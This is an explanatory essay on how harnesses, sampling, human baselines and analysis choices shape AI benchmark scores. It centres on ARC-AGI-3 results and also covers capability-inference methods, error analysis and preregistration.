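A language model plays ARC-AGI-3 through software called a harness, which can affect the score as much as the choice of model does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

A harness that does part of the cognitive task makes a model look more capable than it is. A capable model may also fail because the harness removes something the model relies on, which adds an auxiliary demand.

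### What the builders of a harness choose

| Choice | How it can hide a skill | How it can create the appearance of one |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the observation | The model has to find shapes in rows of digits | The software lists the objects, so the model needn't find them |
| Length of the history | Early discoveries drop out of view | A searchable log makes up for a poor memory |
| Earlier reasoning | The model has to work out the game again before each move | A summary by a stronger model adds conclusions that the tested model never reached |
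| Tools | The model can't run code that it would normally write | A ready-made search program finds the route |
| Number of actions | The test ends while the agent is still exploring | Unlimited attempts let it win by accident |

Whether a harness feature distorts the result depends on the skill being tested. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which has a sandbox for running code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and model the guards' patrols, as well as a script to check its predictions against the screen.

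This would spoil a test of whether Astra can plan a route without help. It matters much less when testing whether Astra can work out an unfamiliar game, because Astra had to discover how the guards moved before it could program their movements. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

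### From launch to July 2026

When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the official leaderboard with 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. All official scores come from the semi-private games.

The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* says that the official leaderboard "will not use a harness". Some software still has to deliver the grids and carry out the moves, so this can only mean that the harness gives no special help. The official version gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt said that the model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn, so a model could leave itself notes.

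ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The analysis prompted OpenAI to look at how its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was playing. Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones, and it spent a long time on each move without making much progress.

OpenAI found two causes in the harness. After every action, the software discarded the model's private reasoning, the text it writes for itself before replying. This left Sol with only its past moves and the brief notes that went with them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, that limit leaves room for only about 42 screens. The sixth level of the game vc33 takes about 50 actions, so the harness could drop a player's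 first moves before the player finished the level.

OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning between actions, and the other, called compaction, summarises old history instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level.

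OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the result is plausible, because any player should do worse if it forgets its own plans. OpenAI reports results only for the two settings together, so the published scores don't show how much each contributed. It also gives no semi-private score for Sol with these settings, so 38.3% should not be compared with the official 7.8%.

The press soon compared scores from the two sets of games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The Opus 5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and was measured on the semi-private games. ARC Prize had also tested Opus 5 at only one level of reasoning effort, because it had little time before the model's release.

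Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's case. He told The Decoder that harnesses built specifically for the benchmark were still not allowed, but that general settings were fair if they were available to all users of the API, the interface through which outside software uses a model. He acknowledged that letting providers use different settings created "a potential parity issue", but thought this was acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and costs.

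According to The Decoder, the parties disputed whether ARC Prize had run OpenAI's models in the official test through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered. If so, some of Opus 5's lead over Sol may have come from the difference in interfaces.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September 2026 ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on the semi-private games. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and keeps only the notes that the model chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own methods for managing context, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort:

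| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The cost of the runs is evidence against the rival explanation that the adapter gave Astra more computation. Runs with the adapter cost less than runs with the Standard harness at every level of effort, and at maximum effort they cost about $17,000 compared with $26,000. On games that Astra solved with both, it used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that models read and write) with the adapter.

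As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the adapter raised the score by 61.5 percentage points, even though there should be little or no private reasoning to retain. Most of that gain probably came from how the adapter handled the history. This comparison doesn't measure how much retained reasoning helps at higher levels of effort, or how much it helped Sol.

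Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with low reasoning. Perhaps a model that can't think privately does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. Researchers could check this by comparing the notes in the two sets of replays. Chance may also have contributed, since ARC Prize uses a single run for each score.

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

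The Next Web's headline overstates the harness's role by crediting it alone. Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7% on the official test with minimal help, so if ARC Prize didn't change the test's harness in between, the newer model accounts for a rise of about 55 points. Switching Astra to the adapter added another 37 points.

The model's share of the 92 points between 7.8% and 99.9% can't be fixed at 55, or at any other number, because the effect of the harness depends on the model. Suppose Sol would have scored 25% on the semi-private games with the adapter. Switching from the Standard harness to the adapter would then add 17 points to Sol's score and 37 to Astra's, while switching to the newer model would add 55 points in the Standard harness and 75 in the adapter. Sol's actual score with the adapter is missing, so the strength of this dependence is unknown.

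### The leading models at the end of 2026

ARC Prize's *Results* gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't state the harness. GPT-6's score there is 99.95%, which matches Astra's adapter result, so the page seems to list each model's best score. The Standard scores below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the results the foundation released on 4 December.

| Model | Standard harness | ARC Prize's results page |
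|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | not given | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | not given | 96.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | not given | 72.4% |

With the Standard harness, Fable 5.2 scores 11 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra and 31 higher than Argon. But on the results page, GPT-6.2 comes first with 100%, followed by Fable with 97.7% and Argon with 97.5%. Faisal confirms that the GPT-6.2 and Argon figures are adapter scores, and Fable's presumably is too.

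The order on the results page means little. GPT-6 Astra's adapter scores varied by about three points across effort levels and did not improve steadily as effort rose, so a gap of 0.2 points between single runs of Fable and Argon is no reason to prefer either one. The scores are also so close to the maximum that a more skilled model could score only slightly higher.

Further down the page, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 35%, Grok 4.7 scores 10%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 5.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.8%. These scores are harder to interpret than the high ones, because the harness matters most here and the page doesn't list it. If Grok's 10% comes from the Standard harness, it may be more comparable to Sol's 7.8%, and better management of its history could raise it a lot. ARC Prize promises in its testing policy to report the two harnesses separately and label them clearly, which it could easily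 do here by adding a column.

### Handcrafted harnesses

Unlike an adapter, other harnesses contain material specific to ARC-AGI-3. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers who could see only three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33) to build harnesses, then tested those harnesses on the whole public set. One of them, the Duke harness, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On BP35, the model scored 0% with or without it.

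*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that neither perception nor the API format was holding the models back, since a model could win through the same interface once it had the right strategy. It also concludes that handcrafted harnesses are a poor measure of progress, because success on the games their builders have seen doesn't carry over to new ones.

Both conclusions are stronger than these two games can support. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the builders had seen. The success on TR87 is therefore an example of a harness carrying over to a new game, and the single failure on BP35 can't show that harnesses generally don't. OpenAI's later result showed that the official interface greatly reduced Sol's performance on the public games. The Duke result does establish that a harness can account for almost all of the performance on one game and none of it on another, so an average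 over a few games could be badly misleading.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a later system that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13% in the official harness and 38% with OpenAI's two settings.

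Part of that gain comes from the researchers' instructions. Sol had to discover the rules of each game, but the researchers told it to do so by writing and testing a model of the rules, which is much of what "modelling" means in ARC-AGI-3. The score therefore shows that Sol can follow this method well, but not whether Sol would have adopted it unprompted.

The scoring procedure also raised the scores. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning effort, and kept the better result. Suppose an agent scores 90 on a game in half of its runs and 50 in the other half, regardless of reasoning effort. Its average is 70, but its expected score under this rule is 80. Their other result, 99%, combines first runs by Claude Opus 4.8 with reruns by Claude Fable 5, so it isn't the score of any one model.

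NVIDIA (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games inside AVO, an agent system it first built to speed up code for graphics chips. AVO stores what the agent learns in a lasting memory, and a supervisor steps in when the agent stops making progress. In the subtitle, NVIDIA says that AVO raised Opus 5's score from a baseline of 30%.

The two scores come from different games and reasoning settings as well as different harnesses. The 30% is from the semi-private games, and the 100% is from the 25 public ones. NVIDIA says the difference should not be read as a measure of AVO's contribution. The missing comparison is a run of Opus 5 on the public games in the official harness, with the same reasoning setting as in AVO.

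A better comparison is with VISTA, an image-based system by Han and colleagues on which AVO's interface is partly based. With Opus 5, both systems completed all 183 public levels, AVO in 6,624 actions and VISTA in 7,542. So Opus 5 needed neither AVO's specific memory system nor its supervisor to finish the games. AVO used only text, which suggests that Opus 5 didn't need images either, at least with good support for its memory. AVO used 12% fewer actions, but any of several differences between the systems could explain this.

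A more elaborate harness doesn't always improve scores. In the ARC-AGI-3 competition, where teams build systems around open models, ARC Prize (2026) noted that one prize-winning entry got its best score with all its extra components switched off. The entrant also found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict leaderboard results. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the competition with a score of 72.56%. That score isn't comparable with any of the others here because the competition uses the fully private games.

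### What each side gets right

ARC Prize argues that a neutral harness makes models comparable. If every model gets the same prompt, the same grids and no tools, a developer can't raise its model's score by hiring engineers to write software for the games. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. Astra made some progress towards this by inventing a compact notation for recording where objects were, what they did and which moves came next.

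OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings people use. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and both ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, retain that reasoning. A test that deletes it puts the model in a situation that it wasn't trained for and that users of those products don't encounter.

The Standard harness has the advantage of being the same for every model, but a model trained to rely on private reasoning loses more under it than one that habitually writes its thoughts in the reply. Writing good notes isn't one of the four capabilities that ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure, so by the benchmark's own definition it is an auxiliary demand. A useful agent will still need to do it on tasks too long to fit in its memory.

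The comparison with people supports OpenAI on this point. ARC Prize's policy is to test humans and machines the same way as far as possible, and human players remember what they were thinking a move ago. Letting a model keep its reasoning between moves makes its situation more like theirs, although giving it a code interpreter makes it less like theirs.

Outsiders can't see everything the adapters do. Each company designs its own, and ARC Prize can't read the private reasoning that OpenAI's adapter preserves. Even the Standard harness isn't fully neutral, because a provider may already run tools behind its API, which makes the border between model and harness partly a commercial decision. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that the best ideas from harnesses would also end up behind the API, just as step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting technique and became a feature of the models themselves.

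The December scores show why it makes sense to report both. Gemini 4 Argon's 97.5% shows how well it can work out unfamiliar games of this kind. Its 49.8% doesn't contradict that, because the model is the same and the adapter contains no game rules. The 49.8% shows how well Argon performs when it must choose what to remember, and Fable does much better under that condition. Before using either score, a buyer should check that its own software manages history in a similar way to the software used in that test.

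### Crossing models with harnesses

A factorial design could separate the effects. Researchers can cross the software's features, though not whole products from different companies, because OpenAI's adapter won't run Claude. Each model would play under four conditions, with its earlier reasoning either kept or discarded and its old history either summarised or deleted. The games, prompt, reasoning effort and action limit would stay the same.

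Two imaginary models might score as follows:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning discarded, history deleted | 30% | 50% |
| Reasoning kept, history deleted | 35% | 75% |
| Reasoning discarded, history summarised | 70% | 52% |
| Reasoning kept, history summarised | 75% | 78% |

Model B leads by 20 points with minimal support and by only 3 with full support. Model A scores lower when it loses old history, while B scores lower when it loses its reasoning. Testing only the first and last conditions, as the two official harnesses roughly do, would show that both models improve but not that they improve for different reasons.

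The summaries need a control too, because if each model writes its own, a good score may partly reflect skill at summarising. One version of the test could give every model the full history in a searchable log instead. Another easy control is to change the prompt about notes. The official prompt tells the model that its reply carries over, but not that its private reasoning will disappear. Adding that information, along with an instruction to write down whatever it will need, would show whether poor notes reflect an inability to keep good ones or just missing instructions. The office agents in Ye's experiment showed a similar difference, since some changed tools readily once the prompt told them to.

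Every model can play the same games in every condition, because a fresh copy remembers nothing from earlier attempts. This makes the comparison much more precise, and it isn't possible with people, who remember what they played. The leading models score above 97% in their adapters, so with full support there would be no differences left to measure. Researchers would need harder games or slightly older models.

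The main obstacle is cost. The 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $359,000, or $30,000 each, even though ARC Prize's policy limits each run to $10,000. At that price, testing three models in four conditions, with three runs of each to measure chance variation, would take 36 runs and cost about $1.1 million. Using 15 of the 55 semi-private games would reduce the total to roughly $290,000.

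## From scores to a claim about capability

Running a model three times on the same 15 games shows how much its score on those games varies by chance. Repeating the same games, however many times, doesn't show how the model would do on other games.

### What counts as the sample

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of trials on average, but its success rate varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. It solves some items nearly every time and others hardly ever. Researchers who want to estimate its average over all items of this kind can divide their runs in several ways:

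| Items | Runs per item | Total runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 60% ± 21 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 60% ± 13 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 60% ± 5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 60% ± 3 points |

If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times with new items, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true average. Each interval extends 1.96 standard errors (SE) either side of the score, where

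SE² = b/n + w/(nr)

Here n is the number of items and r is the number of runs per item. The variance between items, b, is 0.3² = 0.09, and the average variance between runs on the same item, w, is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.09 = 0.15. Extra runs per item shrink only the second term. Treating 1,000 runs on 20 items as 1,000 independent observations would give an uncertainty of 3 points instead of the correct 13.

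Twenty items are enough if the claim is only about those items. A company whose agent fills in the same 20 forms every day can test it on each one 50 times and ignore the variance between forms. To claim that the agent can fill in forms in general, the company would have to test it on more forms.

A published interval can leave out sources of uncertainty that readers assume it includes. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested models on ConceptARC, a set of simple coloured-grid puzzles that each focus on one concept, such as inside and outside. They ran each model three times on 48 test grids and reported that OpenAI's o3 got 74% right, with an interval from 71% to 78%. They calculated the interval by resampling the runs within each grid, so it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of grids.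 Based on the published rates, including it would widen the interval to roughly 63% to 85%. Even this is probably too narrow, because the 48 grids come from only 16 puzzles.

Researchers also need to sample prompt wordings, since small changes can alter a model's answers. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) made 30 versions of each prompt by combining three paraphrases of the instructions with ten layouts. One of their tests shows the model a string such as BBCBB and asks it to respond to the middle letter and ignore the others. For this test they collected 960 answers per model, but these come from only 32 strings, and the evidence that the result holds for other instructions comes from only three paraphrases.

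A thousand runs of one model all come from one subject, unlike results from a thousand human participants. Researchers need several models, preferably from different developers, before they can generalise about language models. But one or two subjects can be enough to show that some subject has an ability. Rane and colleagues point out that animal experiments sometimes use only two subjects, because each animal goes through every condition and serves as its own control.

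### Human comparison groups

Human scores come from samples too, and they depend on the rules of the test. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives people's accuracy on ConceptARC as 91%. Beger and colleagues counted only first attempts in data from the original study and got 73%. With text input, o3 scored 77%, which is 4 points above the lower human figure and 14 points below the higher one. The lower human figure is the fairer comparison, because o3 had one attempt at each grid.

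Researchers sometimes take human scores from old studies instead of testing a new group. For a text version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the sorting rule changes without warning, de Langis and colleagues used human accuracy rates of 70% to 80% from studies published between 1948 and 1997. The best of their six models, all from 2024, scored 44%. Some of the gap may come from the format, since people in the usual version see the cards, while the models receive written descriptions of them. Testing a new group of people on the text version could settle whether it does.

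Instructions and pay also affect human scores. For example, a bonus for each finished game led some ARC-AGI-3 testers to abandon hard games for easier ones. Researchers should therefore report how they recruited participants, what instructions they gave, how much time they allowed and how much they paid.

Researchers who compare an agent with people need to say which human standard they are using. If five people score 20%, 30%, 40%, 90% and 95%, their average is 55%, the median is 40% and the best score is 95%. An agent that scores 60% beats the average and the median but is far behind the best. The best scores show that people can do the task, while the median is more useful for comparing the agent with an ordinary person. A company that wants to know whether an agent can do its accountants' work should compare the agent with accountants.

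### Comparing patterns of answers

Some researchers compare models' answers with people's instead of counting how many are correct. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 258 experiments on everyday reasoning from 100 published papers. They ask, for example, how much someone is to blame for an accident or what a remark implies. Many of these questions have no correct answer.

CogGym stores each experiment as a single specification, which software turns into a web page for people and a prompt for models. People and models therefore get closely matched instructions, materials and response options. The researchers tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, with ten runs per trial.

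Their main measure is R², the squared correlation between the average human answers and the average model answers in an experiment. To estimate how high R² could reasonably be, they split the human participants into two random halves and compared them, correcting for the smaller size of each group.

| | Best model against people | People against people |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
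| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

A high R² means that people and a model rank and space the items similarly, but it ignores differences in overall level. A model that assigned half as much blame as people in every case would still get 1. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared the full distribution of answers. Each model's repeated answers varied too little to represent a group of people, so the researchers asked the model to estimate how people's answers would be distributed. On text, the best model's estimate diverged from people's answers by 0.10, where 0 is a perfect match. The two halves of the human group diverged from each other by 0.05.

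The gap could come from errors in converting the experiments or from unreliable human data. To check, Wu and colleagues recruited 521 new participants for 15 of the experiments. The new participants' answers matched the original human answers with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is good evidence that the gap is real. It also suggests that 0.84 is a more realistic ceiling than 0.93, because a new group differs from the original one in more ways than two halves of the same group differ from each other.

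Models might also differ from people because they reason better. In the 11 experiments with published accuracy figures, people scored 79% and Gemini 73%, and Gemini's answers tended to be more human-like in the experiments where it did better relative to people. These results count against the explanation, but 11 experiments are too few to rule it out for tasks with right answers. For most other tasks, such as judging blame, it isn't clear what a better answer would be.

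The researchers looked for contamination by asking models to name the paper behind each experiment. Gemini named 29 of 175 correctly, but the researchers found no significant relation between how closely its guesses matched the real titles and how human-like its answers were. A model could still have learned from a paper without remembering its title.

Low agreement with people doesn't show that a model lacks a capability, since a model can understand an accident and still assign blame differently than people do. High agreement in one experiment is also weak evidence of a capability, because Gemini matched people almost perfectly in some experiments and hardly at all in others on the same topic, sometimes within a single paper. CogGym doesn't yet include experiments in which later trials depend on earlier answers, so it can't test most of what an agent does.

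### Estimating ability from task demands

Researchers can learn more from a set of passes and failures if they know how demanding each task was. Suppose five memory tasks have demand levels from 1 to 5, and an agent's ability is the highest level it can cope with. Assume that it passes 90% of tasks within its ability and 10% of those beyond it. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Treat all five ability levels as equally likely at the start.
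2. For each ability level, work out how probable the agent's actual results would be.
3. Divide each of these probabilities by their total, which gives the probability of each ability level after the test.

Suppose agent X passes levels 1, 2 and 3 and fails 4 and 5. If its ability is 3, each of the five results had a 90% chance, so the whole pattern had a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. If its ability is 2, the pass at level 3 had only a 10% chance, so the probability falls to 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 6.6%.

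| Ability level | Agent X | Agent Y | Agent Y, with a ramp taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 9% | 43% | 8% |
| 3 | 80% | 5% | 8% |
| 4 | 9% | 43% | 74% |
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 8% |

Both agents passed three of the five tasks. X's ability level is very probably 3, but Y's could easily be 2, if its pass at level 4 was lucky, or 4, if its failure at level 3 was a slip.

The last column shows what happens when a designer has left out a demand. Suppose the level 3 task also required climbing a ramp, and other tests have shown that Y can't climb ramps. Y would have failed that task however good its memory was, so the failure isn't evidence about its memory. Without that result, Y's ability is most likely 4.

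John Burden and colleagues built a more realistic version of this calculation in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*. Their *measurement layout* is a set of equations that link the features of each task and the agent's abilities and biases to the agent's chance of success. If a task needs both vision and navigation, and neither can make up for the other, the layout multiplies the agent's chances of coping with each. Software then infers from the results which combinations of abilities would best explain them.

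The uncertainty in the estimates can be large. From 69 simple tasks in the Animal-AI competition, the researchers estimated one agent's navigation ability at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5.3, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

Nobody knows the true abilities of real agents, so the researchers also tested the method on 30 simulated ones. One team invented the agents' abilities and generated their results on tests of object permanence. A second team, which didn't know the abilities, inferred them correctly for about 75% of the agents. The second team did especially well with agents that had object permanence but one specific weakness. However, it didn't detect the "fraudsters", which used shortcuts such as going to the last place where they had seen the food.

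One simulated agent had object permanence only in tasks with cups, but the layout omitted the type of task. All the other object-permanence tasks involved platforms, so the second team wrongly concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms. This explanation would still have predicted most of the agent's failures on that set of tasks, so accurate predictions on similar tasks are weak evidence that a layout is right. A cup task with a platform, or a hidden-food task with neither, would have revealed the mistake.

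### General demand scales

Building a measurement layout requires expert knowledge of each set of tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, tried to extend the approach to any text question. They wrote 18 scales, most running from 0 to 5 and above, for demands such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

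To estimate a model's ability on one scale, the researchers plot its success rate against the demand level and fit an S-shaped curve. The ability score is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model passes 94% of questions at level 2, 80% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5, its ability score is 4. Refitting the curve to random resamples of the questions would show how uncertain that score is.

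The ratings help explain why one model can score very differently on benchmarks that are all meant to test reasoning. A small DeepSeek model with reasoning abilities of 4.2 to 4.5 got 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that typically require reasoning at levels 0 to 2. It got only 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, where typical levels are around 4 and sometimes 5. It scored slightly lower on GPQA, a science test, than on the easy version of OlymMATH, although GPQA requires less reasoning. GPQA also requires scientific knowledge, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean poor reasoning.

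Treating each scale separately can also distort the estimates. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an analysis of 21 models, explains that the ability score on a scale uses only questions on which no other demand is higher. Suppose a question requires mathematics at level 4 and natural science at level 3, and a model with a mathematical ability of 6 fails because its scientific ability is only 1. The method counts this as a failure in mathematics and leaves the question out of the estimate for science. The method also ignores how several high demands can add up. A model that could meet each of three demands 60% of the time would meet all three only about 22% of the time if its successes were independent. This may partly explain why the DeepSeek model did so badly on OlymMATH Hard.

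No question has a rating above 5, which makes the best current models hard to measure. Any ability score above 5 is an extrapolation from questions that the model mostly gets right. The scales also cover only text questions without tools, so they would need new dimensions to describe an agent's abilities.

The same analysis adds a human reference group to the scales using 183 questions from an international test of pupils aged 13 and 14. It represents the median pupil by an imaginary pupil who correctly answers every question that at least half of the pupils got right and fails all the others. Real pupils are less consistent, missing some easy questions and getting some hard ones right. Fitting the curves to individual pupils' answers would give a better reference and show the range of ability among pupils.

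### Right answers and the rules behind them

Demand ratings don't show whether an agent reached an answer in the intended way. To test this on ConceptARC, Beger and colleagues asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for both the output grid and the rule that produced it. They then judged whether each rule expressed the intended concept, fitted the examples in an unintended way or was wrong. Four of the researchers independently classified the same 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed on an average of about 85% of the rules.

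When the models received text and produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule 73% (o3), 80% (Claude) and 72% (Gemini) of the time, compared with 91% for people. The human figure leaves out the 19% of cases where the person's rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If people had used unintended rules in all of those cases, the figure would fall to 74%, about the same as for the models. That is unlikely, but the real gap could be a good deal smaller than it looks.

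The format may also have contributed, because people saw coloured grids, while the models read digits and often based their unintended rules on those digits. Giving some people the digits would show whether they do the same.

The next table compares how often each model got the grid right with how often it stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right. All three models could run code.

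| | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 57% | 29% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 57% | 7% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 46% | 6% | 24% |

With images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused the colour codes. Accuracy therefore understated their grasp of the concepts. With text, accuracy overstated that grasp for o3 and Gemini, but not for Claude. These models date from 2025 and newer ones probably see images better, but the same comparison would work with any model.

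This all assumes that a stated rule reflects how the model found its answer. Beger and colleagues checked this by comparing each rule with its grid, and the two agreed in 92% to 98% of cases. Agreement is weak evidence when the grid is right, because several rules can lead to the same right answer. It is stronger evidence when the grid is wrong in exactly the way an unintended rule predicts. With text input, 52% of o3's wrong grids came with an unintended rule that fitted the examples.

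Even then, the model could have found the grid in some other way and made up a rule to describe it. A better test would give it new grids on which the intended and stated rules lead to different answers, without asking for a rule. For one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, but Gemini's rule removed the two smallest. A grid with its smallest objects in the middle would show which rule Gemini follows. Researchers would need to repeat this many times, because when the models tried a puzzle three times, their rules all fell into the same category in only about 55% of cases.

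*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to check whether a model applies a rule consistently, with 1,600 newly generated puzzles that have ten test grids each. The best open model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If Qwen3.5-27B had applied the right rule perfectly on some puzzles and failed every grid on the rest, it would have solved all ten grids on about 63% of all puzzles. It may have used rules that worked for only some grids, or made mistakes in applying the right one. A model that applied the right rule with 95% accuracy on each grid would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

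Mondorf and colleagues also examined activity inside the models. The activity clustered mainly by the operation a puzzle required, such as moving or recolouring objects, and not by concepts such as inside and outside. This shows that the models encode information about operations, but not that they use it to find the answer. Researchers could test whether they do by altering the activity and seeing whether the model switches from, say, moving objects to recolouring them.

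### What errors can show

A high score can be misleading. As Rane and colleagues describe, Farrer (1967) showed chimpanzees a picture and rewarded them for choosing the matching one from several options. They soon got more than 90% right, which suggested that they had learned to match. Control conditions showed that they had instead learned 17 separate rules about which option to choose.

The distribution of errors across items can sometimes reveal this kind of strategy. Suppose two agents take a matching test with 20 pictures and two options per trial. Agent A has memorised the answers for 17 pictures and guesses on the other three. Agent B knows the matching rule but makes occasional slips. Both score about 92%. With 40 trials per picture, A makes about 20 errors on each of three pictures and none on the rest, while B makes about three on every picture. Repeated runs on the same items therefore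 help to distinguish the two agents, even though they do little to support a general claim.

If A had memorised all 20 answers, it would make no errors to analyse, and the tester would need new pictures, as in the pigeon experiments on matching.

Errors can also distinguish agents that fail for different reasons. In the card-sorting test by de Langis and colleagues, an agent that picked at random among the three possible rules would be right a third of the time, and its errors would be split equally between the rule that had just stopped working and the third rule. Gemma2-9B came close to this pattern, with 27% of its answers correct and 36% in each category of error. Qwen2-7B was right 44% of the time, but 50% of its answers followed the old rule and only 6% were other errors. Gemma may not have understood the task, whereas Qwen seems to have had trouble abandoning a rule. To check, the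 experimenters could tell both models whenever the rule changes and see whether only Qwen improves.

Researchers should choose error categories before looking at the results, because almost any set of mistakes will show some pattern. If they notice an unexpected pattern afterwards, they can test it on new items.

### Preregistration and replication

The same problem affects every other choice in an experiment. If a prompt change has no effect and researchers run 20 independent tests of it at the usual 5% significance threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant (1 − 0.95²⁰). Reporting only that test would be misleading, even if the researchers had good reasons for each attempt.

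Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much choices about design and analysis can affect a result. She tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. She produced 2,430 versions of the experiment by varying the model, the prompt, the questions, the treatment of outliers and other choices. Depending on the version, models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse effect.

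Psychologists have dealt with this problem through preregistration, which means publicly recording the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. One reason was a large replication project published in 2015. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and their effects were about half as large.

Vaccaro proposes a similar procedure for experiments with AI agents. Researchers would record the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings, the rules for excluding answers and the main analysis. They would also disclose how many prompts and models they had already tried. If they expected to adjust the difficulty after a pilot, they would state the rule in advance, such as using harder items if accuracy exceeds 90%. They could still report unplanned findings if they labelled them exploratory.

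Horton and colleagues see little point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes the problem worse, because researchers can easily try hundreds of versions and report only one. She is right, but preregistering a single cheap experiment offers little protection, because someone could try many versions privately, register the one that worked and run it again. The requirement to disclose earlier attempts helps only if researchers are honest.

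When runs are cheap, a better plan is to preregister a range of models, prompts and settings, run all of them and report every result. Vaccaro includes this option. Readers can then see whether an effect appears in 90% of versions or in 10%. When a test costs $30,000 a run, researchers can test fewer versions, so it is more important to choose the main comparison beforehand.

The plan should also state what would count as failure. In a test of whether an agent remembers where food is hidden, researchers might commit to claiming that it does only if it beats a rule-following agent without memory by at least 10 percentage points on new layouts. They couldn't then lower the threshold after seeing a gap of 4 points.

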